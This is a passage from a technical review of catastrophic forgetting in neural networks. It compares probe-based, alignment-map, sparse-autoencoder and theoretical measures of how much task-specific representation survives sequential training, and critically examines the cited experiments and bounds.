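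The two rows start so far apart because only the probe has been fitted to the task at that point. The head for a task that the network hasn't trained on performs at chance, which is 20% with five classes. The probe is refitted on labelled examples of the task at every checkpoint, including those before the network trains on the task, and general features may be enough for the probe to reach 60%.

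Dividing by a small gain also makes the measure noisy. If the probe's later accuracy were 64% instead of 62%, its relative loss would fall from 89% to 78%. The same two-point rise in output accuracy would lower the output's relative loss only from 92% to 88%.

### Early and late tasks in MiniImageNet

Hess and colleagues randomly split the 100 classes of MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 of the tasks in sequence, with a separate head for each, and held out the last to test the representation on a task it had not been trained on. They repeated the experiment with five random splits and reported averages.

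The results for the sixth task were much like those in the invented example. Probe accuracy on it rose while the network trained on the first five tasks, but output accuracy stayed at chance. Training on the sixth task raised both, and training on later tasks then erased nearly all of those gains. For most tasks after the first few, probe accuracy lost at least as large a share of its gain as output accuracy did.

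The representation seemed to retain the earliest tasks, especially the first, better than later ones. The output lost almost all of its gain on the earliest tasks, but relative forgetting in the representation levelled off at a much lower value after one or two more tasks. This is partly because the first task's gain is measured from a network with random weights, so it includes all the general visual features that the network learned from its first photographs. Later tasks need many of the same features and could have reinforced them.

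### Training again without the task

To check this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Such a network cannot remember anything about the missing task, but it can learn whatever the other tasks have in common with it. They call the difference between the two networks' probe accuracies on the missing task the exclusion difference:

$$\text{EXC}_{i,j} = \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\text{all tasks}} - \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\text{without task } j}.$$

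If it is above zero after training on task $i$, the full network has kept something about task $j$ that it couldn't have learned elsewhere. For the first nine tasks, the differences in percentage points were:

| Task left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the task | 23.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| After all 19 tasks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

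The average falls from 15.4 points to 1.0. The first task, which had seemed the most durable, has the smallest difference at the end of the sequence. By then, having trained on it gives the network almost no advantage over one that never saw it.

All nine final differences are positive, so a small amount of task-specific information may survive. Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large to tell whether it does. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because each uses the same fully trained networks. Those networks have also trained on one more task than their counterparts, which could slightly improve their general features.

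The exclusion baseline can't show whether the network kept its general features throughout or lost and relearned them. A network that completely forgot the edge and texture features it learned on the first task, then relearned them from the tenth, would get the same final score as one that had kept them.

The same control appears in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), the reference for successful forgetting is a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without the class to be forgotten. Its output accuracy on that class is zero, but a linear probe on its activations classifies 45% of the class's images correctly. Several unlearning methods also reduce output accuracy on the class to zero, while a probe can still recover the class strongly. Their probe accuracy should be compared with 45%, because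 a probe reaches that level on a network that never learned the class.

### A reproduction on CIFAR-100

Hess and colleagues found the same trends in a ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence, though some effects were smaller, which they attributed to the shorter sequence. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) independently reproduced the central curve in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* They trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-100 sequence with no protection against forgetting, fitted probes for the fifth task during training, and averaged five runs. Probe accuracy quickly fell back to its level before the network had trained on that task. They followed only one task and did not repeat the exclusion baseline, so their result confirms that the gain from training on a task is lost but doesn't test the explanation for the accuracy that remains.

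They also looked at images that a network can classify only by memorising them. The memorisation score of a training image is the chance that a network labels it correctly if trained on that image, minus the chance if not. Images with high scores tend to be unusual examples of their class, which general patterns don't cover. Yet probe accuracy rose and fell in the same way on these images as on test images, even for those with the highest scores.

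Surprisingly, a probe could also classify many of these images using representations the network had learned from other tasks. Kozal and colleagues had computed the scores by training networks on the whole dataset at once, and they conclude that such scores may not identify what a network memorises when it learns tasks one after another. The images came from the training set, so the probe had presumably been trained on them too, which would make them easier for it to classify.

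### A network that cannot forget

If the forgotten features were useful only for their own task, losing them would not matter to someone who wants a good general representation. Zhang and colleagues had made a similar argument, that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are largely separate. Hess and colleagues tested this idea by saving a copy of the network after every task and evaluating the copies as an ensemble on the held-out task. They ran each image through all the copies, joined the activations into one vector, and fitted one linear probe to these vectors. The copies come from the same training run as the ordinary network, so the ensemble differs only in having forgotten nothing.

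The ordinary network's probe accuracy on the held-out task ended 24.9 points above a random network's, and the ensemble's ended 36.5 points above. The first task contributes equally to both gains. Without that contribution, Hess and colleagues report improvements of 9.3% and 27.4%. These must be relative increases rather than percentage points, because subtracting the same amount from both gains would leave them 11.6 points apart.

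The ensemble's vector is much longer than a single network's, and extra dimensions make it easier for a linear probe to separate classes. Compressing the vector to the length of a single network's, by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most, made the ensemble slightly worse, but it still clearly beat the ordinary network. Some of the features that a network forgets would therefore have helped with new tasks.

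A common alternative is to compare the ordinary network with one trained on all the data together, but this overstates the cost of forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, divided CIFAR-100 at random into four parts, so that each part contained every class, and trained a network on one part after another. They then fitted probes for all hundred classes:

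| Network | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on one part at a time | 64.6% |
| Ensemble of its saved copies | 70.4% |
| Trained at each stage on all the parts so far | 74.3% |
| Trained from scratch on everything at once | 75.2% |

The ensemble recovers 5.8 of the 9.7 points between the first and third rows. The paper attributes the other 3.9 to the network never having been trained on the parts together, which makes it harder to find features that hold across all of them.

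The ensemble's copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained, so the later copies may have had a worse starting point than copies of a network with perfect memory. The 2026 experiments checked for this by taking the copies from networks trained with LwF, and the ensemble did no better.

### Which training methods keep task-specific features

Methods that try to prevent forgetting look different when judged by the exclusion difference and the accuracy on the held-out task. Hess and colleagues compared several of these methods on the MiniImageNet sequence. Memory Aware Synapses, like EWC, penalises changes to important parameters. PackNet reserves a share of the parameters for each task and does not change them afterwards. The table gives the average probe accuracy on each task just after the network learns it, and the gain over a random network on the held-out task.

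| Method | Probe just after each task | Gain on held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.0% | 24.9 points |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1% | 30.9 points |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 79.2% | 25.9 points |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 points |
| LwF | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| Ensemble | 86.4% | 36.5 points |

Replay with few images and Memory Aware Synapses had lower relative forgetting than plain training but gained about as much on the held-out task. A likely reason is that they learned less from each task to begin with. PackNet forgot nothing, but what it learned for one task helped little on the others. LwF came closest to the ensemble, and its exclusion difference on the sixth task stayed above zero, so it kept some information specific to that task. More replay improved the general representation, but the final exclusion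 difference remained small even with 100 images per class.

Networks trained without an output head may only appear to forget less. Hess and colleagues tested supervised contrastive loss and Barlow Twins, which learns without labels by making the network respond alike to two altered copies of an image. The exclusion difference ended near zero on average with both. Barlow Twins gained little from training on any particular task, but its features were more useful for the other tasks. The network would then keep relearning those features on later tasks, which Hess and colleagues suggest makes it seem to forget less. They decline to call the forgetting catastrophic here because these methods have no output accuracy to compare it with.

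### Which claims survive

These experiments are evidence against the claim that the features specific to an old task mostly survive in the representation. When a network trains on many similar tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting, a probe refitted for an old task is about as accurate as it would be if the network had never trained on that task.

However, general features do accumulate. Probe accuracy on the held-out task kept improving through the sequence without any marked decline, as Zhang and colleagues had also found. Someone who only needs to classify the old images again can still refit a classifier and benefit from the model's features, whichever task they came from.

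The objection is also weaker when the old task was much richer than what followed. Davari and colleagues' VGG-16 had a probe accuracy of 64.5% on ImageNet after it had learned the bird species. A network trained only on about 6,000 photographs of birds could hardly have learned to separate a thousand varied classes, so most of that accuracy must have come from the ImageNet training.

Trivedi and Melwani found that the last layer retained 76% of its probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task, as accuracy fell from 0.616 to 0.468. They don't report probing an untrained network or one that skipped the task, so their result doesn't show how much of the retained accuracy came from training on that task. If a probe on the untrained network had scored 0.40, for example, the last layer would have lost 69% of its gain over the untrained network, and the remaining 31% might still have come from the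 other nine tasks.

### What this suggests about a probe for one concept

None of these experiments followed a probe for a single concept, so any lesson for such probes is an inference. Suppose one probe detects whether a text is angry or friendly, and another detects references to a fictional company that a language model learned about in one phase of fine-tuning. Almost any later training on ordinary text will involve tone, so a refitted tone probe should keep working. If the later data never mentions the company, a refitted company probe should drift back towards its accuracy before that fine-tuning phase.

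A network may forget a concept even if the concept is general. Hess and colleagues also started the MiniImageNet sequence from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, whose features already suited the tasks very well. The network quickly lost much of this advantage as it trained on five classes at a time. They suspect that it forgot these general features because no single five-class task could teach them again. If so, how well a probe keeps working depends on whether training on the later data uses the distinction it detects. The features in Zhang and colleagues' artificial tasks similarly decayed whenever a task didn't use them.

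An old probe may fail to detect a concept even if later training maintains that concept in the network. If the network forgets a feature and relearns it, the new version may lie along a different direction.

Researchers can also fit a probe to a checkpoint saved before the phase in which the model learned the concept. If that probe scores nearly as high as one fitted just after the phase, a high probe score on the updated model is little evidence that the model has kept anything it learned in that phase.

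## Mapping the new representation back onto the old one

A refitted probe can use any feature in the new representation, including features the network learned after the old task. Another design keeps the old readout and puts a map in front of it that aligns the new representation with the old one. The accuracy this recovers measures how much of the loss came from changes in the activations that a simple map can undo.

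### Rotations and general linear maps

Let each row of a matrix $Y$ hold the old network's activations for one input, and the same row of $X$ the new network's activations for that input. Subtracting each column's mean takes care of any shift of all the points together. A Procrustes map then turns the new points rigidly and rescales them all by one factor:

$$\min_{s,\,R}\ \|sXR - Y\|_F^2 \quad \text{with } R^\top R = I.$$

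Given the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, the solution is $R = UV^\top$, which may include a reflection, and $s = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\|X\|_F^2$. The map doesn't change the shape of the cloud of points, so if it restores the old readout to full accuracy, the update must have preserved whatever part of that shape the readout depends on.

A general linear map has no such constraint, so it can stretch one direction, shrink another and slide points sideways. The best fit, $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$, minimises $\|XA - Y\|_F^2$ over all matrices $A$. For a layer with 512 activations, the map has 262,656 free parameters including the offset, against 131,329 for a Procrustes map. With fewer than about 500 inputs, it can reproduce the old activations perfectly whatever the update did, so experimenters have to test it on inputs they did not use for fitting.

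A Procrustes map and a general linear map can differ greatly in how much of the old probe's accuracy they restore. Suppose the points are spread evenly within each of the clouds around (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and new training moves every point $(x, y)$ to $(x + 5y, y)$. The old probe, which uses only the first coordinate, is now right for 74% of the points. The best Procrustes map rotates the plane by about 15 degrees and raises the accuracy only to 76%. A general linear map can subtract five times the second coordinate from the first, which restores the accuracy to 100%.

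The general map also has a convenient property. If the old probe's weights are $w$, its scores on the old activations are $Yw$, and its scores after the map are

$$XAw = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top (Yw).$$

Applying the old probe after the map gives the least-squares predictions of the old scores from the new activations. This is the same as fitting a new linear probe to the old probe's scores instead of the labels, so someone repairing a single probe, for instance on an updated language model, needs to fit only 513 numbers. It also means the mapped probe can't beat the best linear probe on the same data. A probe refitted to the labels may do better because it can use features that the old probe ignored.

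Hess and colleagues' objection to refitted probes also applies to a general map, even though the map needs no labels. A network trained to classify images tends to arrange its last-layer activations by class, so the old activations encode the old network's predictions. Fitting a general map to them comes close to refitting a probe with those predictions as labels. A network that had never trained on the old task might therefore score well after such a map, as it might with a refitted probe. A Procrustes map is much less able to rebuild the old arrangement from other features, so accuracy recovered by a rotation is better evidence that the old structure survived.

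### An old task head is an old probe

When each task has its own head, the old heads already provide a test of old probes. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep Moving* that no gradients flow through a task's readout while the network trains on a later task, so the readout's weights don't change.

Many of the output accuracies in task-incremental experiments are therefore accuracies of old probes. The large drops that Davari and colleagues measured under plain fine-tuning came entirely from changes in the activations, so they are direct evidence that a probe on the last layer can lose accuracy as the model is trained on new data.

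This doesn't hold for every training method or layer. With replay or LwF, experimenters usually keep training the old heads, so Anthes and Thorat's team had to freeze them to make the comparison fair. Image classifiers also change most in their last layer, so a probe on an earlier layer may stay accurate for longer.

An old probe can survive a great deal of movement, because it reads only a few directions. A head for ten classes reads at most ten directions, however many activations the layer has, and a probe for one concept reads one. If $C$ and $N$ are matrices whose columns span the directions that the head reads and the remaining directions, any change in activations splits into

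$$\Delta h = \Delta h\, CC^\top + \Delta h\, NN^\top.$$

The second part has no effect on the head's scores. The first part can change them, but the change isn't always harmful. For example, a correctly classified point that moves away from the decision boundary stays on the correct side.

In *Keep Moving*, Anthes and colleagues measured both parts in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. With strong regularization, EWC and LwF preserved accuracy on the first task by holding the activations still in all directions, but the network learned new tasks less well. Replay preserved that accuracy equally well while the activations kept moving in both parts.

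In a smaller experiment to test cause and effect, the team trained a linear network with 11 hidden units on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9. During the second task, they removed from every update the component that moved activations along the directions the first head used. The network performed about as well on the first task as if they had frozen the hidden layer, and learned the second as well as an unrestricted network. Restricting the remaining directions too hurt performance on the second task without improving it on the first.

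A similar restriction nearly stopped forgetting in a deep network trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. It needed the old task's data to estimate which directions mattered, so it is more useful for analysis than for training.

### How much a rotation recovers

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes and colleagues used a Procrustes map to find what kind of movement in the representation makes old heads fail. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then on ten CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes, with a new head for each task. They ran this five times, assigning classes to tasks at random. After each task, they fitted a new linear readout for every task in the sequence to separate readout misalignment from true forgetting.

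The new readouts lost much less accuracy than the original heads, so misalignment was the largest part of the loss. The team then aligned each task's activations to those recorded just after the network had learned the task, using only a rotation, a shift and a uniform rescaling. This closed about half of the accuracy gap between the original heads and the new readouts. Roughly half of the misalignment was therefore movement that kept the representation's shape, and the rest changed its shape. The team did not fit a general linear map, so their result doesn't show how much of the other half a stretch or a shear would explain.

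A change in a representation's shape can make an old readout less accurate without destroying information. In a toy model by Masip and colleagues, the second task used the same features as the first in the same way, and training on it strengthened them. A refitted probe lost almost no accuracy, but the original readout lost about a fifth of its accuracy because its weights suited the weaker features. If training strengthens some features more than others, a Procrustes map can't compensate, since it has only one scale factor for all of them.

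Anthes and colleagues also varied the width of the final hidden layer. Wider layers had less true forgetting, less rigid movement and less change of shape, although networks of all widths initially learned each task equally well. In Davari and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, extra width had helped the probe's accuracy but not the output's. The two experiments differ in several ways. For example, Anthes's team widened only one layer and started from a network that had already learned CIFAR-10. Width may have helped in their experiment because a ten-class head reads at most ten directions in a layer of any width, so more of the movement in a wider layer can fall outside those directions.

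#### Features from other tasks

To check whether their new readouts were using features from earlier tasks, Anthes and colleagues also fitted readouts for tasks that the network hadn't trained on yet. Accuracy on these tasks was well above chance, so features did transfer. But accuracy on a task jumped when the network trained on it, and stayed above its earlier level while the network learned several more tasks. They concluded that transfer can't fully explain the readouts' performance and that the network had kept some of what it learned from the task.

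The jump shows that training on the task added something. The later accuracy is weaker evidence, because the baseline was measured before the task and later tasks could have improved the general features.

When Hess and colleagues accounted for this with their exclusion baseline, the advantage of having trained on a task almost vanished. Their finding is stronger evidence on this point, but they used longer sequences of smaller tasks and a different network, so Anthes's networks may still have retained something task-specific.

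The way Anthes's team averaged the curves makes them even harder to interpret. They aligned the tasks by when the network had learned each one, and only the first of the ten has nine tasks after it. The later points on the curve therefore come mainly from early tasks, whose probe accuracy fell least in the experiments by Hess and colleagues. Kozal and colleagues followed a single task in the middle of a CIFAR-100 sequence and saw its probe accuracy return to its level before the network trained on that task.

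### Applying an old probe before and after a linear map

Filus and colleagues fitted a general linear map and compared four ways of training a ResNet-18. They used two short sequences, CIFAR-10 in two tasks of five classes and 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet in two tasks of 20, and a longer one that split all of Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes. The methods were plain training, LwF, EWC and DER++. The last of these stores some old images and trains the network to match both their labels and the scores that it gave them earlier. On CIFAR-10, the networks' own heads gave these accuracies:

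| Training method | First task, just after learning it | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |

EWC started 21 points lower than plain training and lost just as many points, so its settings were probably a poor fit for the sequence. Its results are therefore limited evidence about EWC in general.

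Just after each task, Filus and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the task's classes from the network's activations. They later applied this probe, without refitting it, to the updated network's activations for the task's test images, both directly and after the linear map, which they fitted on the task's training images. In both short sequences, the old probe lost the most accuracy under plain training and EWC, and the map recovered most of it. Recovery was complete only for LwF.

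In the ten-task sequence, the old probe's accuracy without the map dropped quickly to just above zero under plain training and EWC (chance is 5% with 20 classes), and fell more slowly under LwF and DER++. With the map, accuracy stayed nearly constant for LwF as tasks accumulated. For the other methods, the map recovered much of the loss, but gradually less with each added task. The paper's main text reports this decline only for plain training and DER++, while its appendix includes EWC.

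The LwF result fits how the method works, since its penalty on changed outputs discourages movement along the directions that the old heads use. It also fits the earlier finding by Hess and colleagues that LwF retained some task-specific information when most of the other methods did not. Filus and colleagues conclude that LwF keeps the drift largely linear, though their experiments don't test why.

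The gradual decline for the other methods has at least two possible causes. The network may have erased some of the information, or the representation may have changed in a way that no linear map can undo. A probe refitted with labels would help distinguish them, because it could find class information that the map failed to realign. Filus and colleagues report refitted classifiers for individual concepts but not for the task's classes, so their results don't divide the remaining loss the way Anthes's do.

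### Sparse autoencoder latents as units of forgetting

Accuracy on a whole task can't show which features the network lost. To look at a finer scale, Filus and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $g$ sets all but the largest entries of $z$ to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and many latents respond to one recognisable pattern. The images that most strongly activated one latent in these experiments were of penguins, and those for another were of brown, furry objects.

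Filus and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the activations from just after each task, with twice as many latents as activations and about ten latents active per image. They then kept the encoder fixed. Each latent is a linear score with a cut-off, so the fixed encoder acts as a large set of probes for the old representation, each detecting one pattern.

They counted a latent as active for a task if it exceeded its own average on at least 5% of the task's training images. Many of these latents became inactive after the network learned another task. The inactive share was largest with plain training and EWC, and smaller with LwF and DER++. Applying the linear map made many latents active again, and with LwF on the short Tiny ImageNet sequence almost none stayed inactive. In the ten-task sequence, the inactive share grew with every method as the network learned more tasks. The map reduced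 it substantially, but less for DER++ than for LwF.

#### A lenient test for lost concepts

Some latents remained silent after the map. For each of these, Filus and colleagues tried to predict from the new activations which images had activated it in the old network. They called a concept "decodable" if the prediction's F1 score was above zero and "lost" only if it was exactly zero. By this test, they found no lost concepts.

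The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the images correctly flagged, $FP$ those wrongly flagged and $FN$ those missed. It is zero only if the classifier doesn't flag a single image correctly. Suppose a concept occurs in 5% of images and a classifier flags half of all images by tossing a coin. It will catch half of the concept's images by luck, and its F1 score will be 0.09. Filus and colleagues also gave the rare and common classes equal total weight when they trained the classifiers, which makes a classifier flag more images. A score of exactly zero would be hard to get even if the network had erased the concept.

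One concept in the decodable group, a latent whose strongest images included several cats and cars, had an F1 score of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it, so chance is 0.5. If the classifier did equally well on both kinds of image, the concept occurred in about 6% of them, and only about one flagged image in six contained it. The new activations retain some information about the concept, but if a monitor relied on it, most of its flags would be wrong.

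Filus and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't absolute and that a partial loss can amount to forgetting in practice. Their average scores are more informative than the count of lost concepts. Over the ten-task sequence, these averages fell for plain training and DER++ but barely changed for LwF. DER++ preserved the accuracy of the network's own head much better than EWC did, yet its silent concepts were harder to decode, so a method can preserve accuracy even as the features behind it change.

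The scores still lack an exclusion baseline, which is a comparison with a network that never trained on the old task. Such a network might also encode birds or penguins. Filus and colleagues compared their latents with shuffled image embeddings. This shows that the latents capture coherent patterns, but not that the updated network retained them from the old task.

#### How far to trust the latents

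Masip and colleagues reached a less optimistic result with a related tool, the crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, with one shared set of latents and a separate decoder for each checkpoint. The decoder vectors show where and how strongly each checkpoint encodes the same feature. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each and identified the five most important features for each task. They then built a new head for the old task from those features' current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance.

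If the features had only changed direction, this head should have recovered the lost accuracy. It recovered the accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but only marginally on the others. Masip and colleagues infer that the features had mostly faded, meaning their vectors had become shorter.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large recoveries that Filus and colleagues found. The rebuilt head used five features with fixed weights, while a linear map uses the whole representation and can amplify a weakened feature. How well amplification works depends on how much the other features interfere. Masip and colleagues regard their results as preliminary, and used a different kind of network and a longer sequence of tasks than the two-task experiments did.

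Latents also have weaknesses as units of forgetting. Masip and colleagues note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features. An autoencoder may also split one concept among several latents, or a specific latent may activate in place of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. Filus and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations, so a substantial part may be outside the analysis. Their results were stable across ten runs and several autoencoder settings, but they ran these checks mostly on the two-task LwF network, where recovery was easiest.

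### Fitting a map without the old data

The maps above need inputs from the old task. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, did without them by mapping in the opposite direction, from old activations to new ones. Their classifier, like the one Davari and colleagues fitted to five images per class, picks the class with the nearest average activation. The stored averages, called prototypes, go out of date when the network changes. To update them, the researchers run the current task's images through the old and new networks, fit a linear map between the two sets of activations, and apply it to the prototypes.

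They trained a ResNet-18 with LwF on ten tasks and measured its accuracy on all the classes together. They compared their map with an earlier method that shifts each prototype according to how nearby points have moved. ImageNet100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Correction to old prototypes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Local shifts | 40.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
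| Linear map | 45.4% | 34.2% | 51.4% |

Local shifts made almost no difference, so the points in these networks did not mainly drift in parallel. The linear map helped on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it did about as well as storing 20 images of each old class and recomputing the prototypes from them.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also recomputed the prototypes from all the old training data, which gave higher accuracy than the map. They attribute the remaining gap to fitting the map on the new task's images alone. Such a map is reliable only for the kinds of variation in those images, and old classes may differ in other ways. They conclude that very little of the crucial features is forgotten, but they trained their networks with methods designed to limit forgetting, so the conclusion may not hold for plain fine-tuning.

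*DuoCL* (2026) has a way to fit a map when few old samples are available. With $F_{\text{pre}}$ and $F_{\text{post}}$ holding the samples' activations before and after the update, it minimises

$$\|F_{\text{pre}}T - F_{\text{post}}\|_F^2 + \gamma\|T - I\|_F^2,$$

which gives $T = (F_{\text{pre}}^\top F_{\text{pre}} + \gamma I)^{-1}(F_{\text{pre}}^\top F_{\text{post}} + \gamma I)$. The second term pulls the map towards the identity matrix $I$, which leaves activations unchanged. In any direction where the samples have no activation at all, the solution is exactly the identity. The method therefore assumes that the network hasn't moved wherever it has no evidence of movement. That is safer than extrapolating from a handful of samples, but it leaves the drift in those directions uncorrected.

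A more flexible map doesn't reliably do better than a linear one. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues got 45.4% with a linear map and 43.7% with a small nonlinear network, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Filus and colleagues found that a three-layer nonlinear map was usually slightly worse than the linear one, and its few gains were one to three extra concepts.

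Pretrained vision transformers may be different. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a linear map compensated adequately for the drift but predicted the new activations with large errors. It proposes a weakly nonlinear map instead. Large prediction errors don't necessarily affect classification, because they may lie in directions that the readout doesn't use.

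## Theory of why features and classifiers are lost at different rates

In experiments, a network's readouts usually lose more accuracy than its representations, and a linear map can recover much of the loss. Theorists have tried to derive this pattern from how networks train. Each theory simplifies the network differently, so it makes clear predictions for only some readouts.

### A bound on how far the representation drifts

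In *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, Joonkyu Kim, Yejin Kim and Jy-yong Sohn turn the alignment map into a quantity they can analyse. Let $h_t^k(x)$ be the activations of layer $k$ for input $x$ after the network has learned task $t$, and let $\Delta t$ be the number of tasks it learns afterwards. Their representation discrepancy is

$$D_t^k(\Delta t) = \min_T \max_{x \in X_t} \|h_t^k(x) - T\,h_{t+\Delta t}^k(x)\|_2,$$

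where $X_t$ holds the old task's inputs. The matrix $T$ plays the part of an alignment map, but it minimises the worst error on any input, while the maps that Filus and colleagues fitted minimise the average error.

When the discrepancy $D$ is small, $T$ maps the new activations close to the old ones, so any linear classifier $C$ on the old activations has a counterpart $CT$ on the new ones with nearly the same scores. Refitting a probe can therefore nearly recover its old scores. For a single probe with weights $w$, no score changes by more than $\|w\|D$. A large discrepancy is harder to interpret because it can come from one unusual input or from a direction that no probe uses.

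The matrix also has no offset. In the two-cloud example, shifting every point by (3, 0) doesn't reduce the accuracy of a refitted probe. But the shift moves the old point (−3, 0) to the origin, and no matrix can move a point off the origin, so the discrepancy is 3. In the networks that Kim and colleagues trained, the discrepancy rose with representation forgetting, so it was a reasonable substitute there.

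Their main theorem limits the discrepancy at one layer by the movement at the layer below. Let $R^k$ be the length of the longest activation vector that layer $k$ produced for the old task just after learning it. Let $\omega$ be the furthest that any old input's activations have since moved at layer $k-1$, divided by $R^{k-1}$. Then

$$D_t^k(\Delta t) \le \mu\,c\,R^k\,\frac{\omega^2 + \omega}{\omega^2 + 1}.$$

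The constant $\mu$ compares the most that a layer could amplify its input with how much it amplifies the old task's inputs. The constant $c$ measures how much the ReLU function, which sets negative activations to zero, shortens the activation vectors. Both constants are at least 1.

The fraction is 0.11 at $\omega = 0.1$, 0.6 at $\omega = 0.5$ and 1 at $\omega = 1$. It peaks at about 1.21 near $\omega = 2.4$, then falls back towards 1. (The paper gives the peak as 1.35, which doesn't match its formula.) Kim and colleagues assume that $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of new tasks, so the bound rises during a forgetting phase and then levels off in a saturation phase.

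A second theorem concerns how soon the bound levels off. It assumes that training on one task changes each weight matrix by a relative amount of at most $\gamma m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the network's width and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If $\Delta t_{\text{sat}}$ is the number of tasks until the peak, then

$$\frac{1}{\Delta t_{\text{sat}}} \le (\sqrt{2}-1)\,\gamma\,m^{-\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(\lambda\mu c)^i}{\lambda},$$

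where $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which any weight matrix's norm grows. Every additional layer adds a term to the sum, so the theorem permits faster forgetting near the output. A wider network has a lower speed limit. If $\beta$ were 1/2, for example, quadrupling the width would halve it. But a limit on speed doesn't prove that deep layers actually forget faster, only that the argument can't rule it out.

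#### The plateau follows from the definition

The matrix $T$ can be zero, in which case the error for each input is the length of its old activation vector. The discrepancy therefore can never exceed $R^k$, whatever happens to the network. Because $\mu$ and $c$ are at least 1, the bound has reached this ceiling by $\omega = 1$. For larger $\omega$, the bound gives no information beyond the definition, and it would level off in the same way if the network had erased everything.

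One of the theorem's assumptions is also weaker than it looks. It requires, for each layer, a matrix that maps the later weights onto the earlier ones. Kim and colleagues looked for such matrices in a nine-layer network after 20 tasks and in a ResNet after 50, and the fitting error fell to zero. But for a square weight matrix, one exists whenever the later weights are invertible, so finding it is little evidence that training preserved anything.

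#### Testing the bound

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Kim and colleagues trained a nine-block ResNet on 50 tasks in sequence, with either two CIFAR-100 classes or five ImageNet classes per task, and refitted probes for the first task as training continued. Representation forgetting rose for about ten tasks and then roughly leveled off, while the network still held some information about the first task. Deeper blocks reached this plateau after fewer tasks, and networks with more channels took longer. The estimates of when the plateau began are rough because they come from the first peak of a fourth-degree polynomial fitted to each curve.

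Across the nine blocks, the final loss of probe accuracy also rose in proportion to $R^k$, as the theory suggests. But $R^k$ grew steadily with depth, so anything else that grows with depth would also have fitted. The scale of a layer is also arbitrary in a ReLU network, because doubling one layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights doubles $R^k$ and the discrepancy without changing the network's output.

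The tests tracked only the first task, so the plateau may come from features that the model also learns from later tasks, as it did in the experiments by Hess and colleagues.

### Neural collapse and the replay buffer

Representation discrepancy leaves out the classifier, so it can't explain why the classifier fails first. Lanzillotta and colleagues study the representation and the classifier together to explain why a small replay buffer prevents most forgetting in the representation (deep forgetting) but not in the output (shallow forgetting).

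The explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss can still fall if the classes move further apart, and the last layer's activations settle into a regular arrangement. The activations for each class's training examples converge towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and spread out as evenly as possible, so that the cosine of the angle between any two of $K$ classes is $-1/(K-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The head's weights for each class also align with that class's mean.

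These $K$ class means span only $K-1$ directions. A ten-class network with 512 activations therefore arranges its training data along nine directions, and the head uses only those nine. Changes along the other 503 directions don't affect the loss.

#### Old classes without replay

Lanzillotta and colleagues assume that when a network trains on new classes and stores nothing from the old ones, images from the old classes behave like images of classes it has never seen, with class means that have no component along the directions the head uses. The group's measurements support this. Shortly after each switch to a new task, the old class means lost nearly all their length in those directions and became indistinguishable in this respect from the classes of future tasks.

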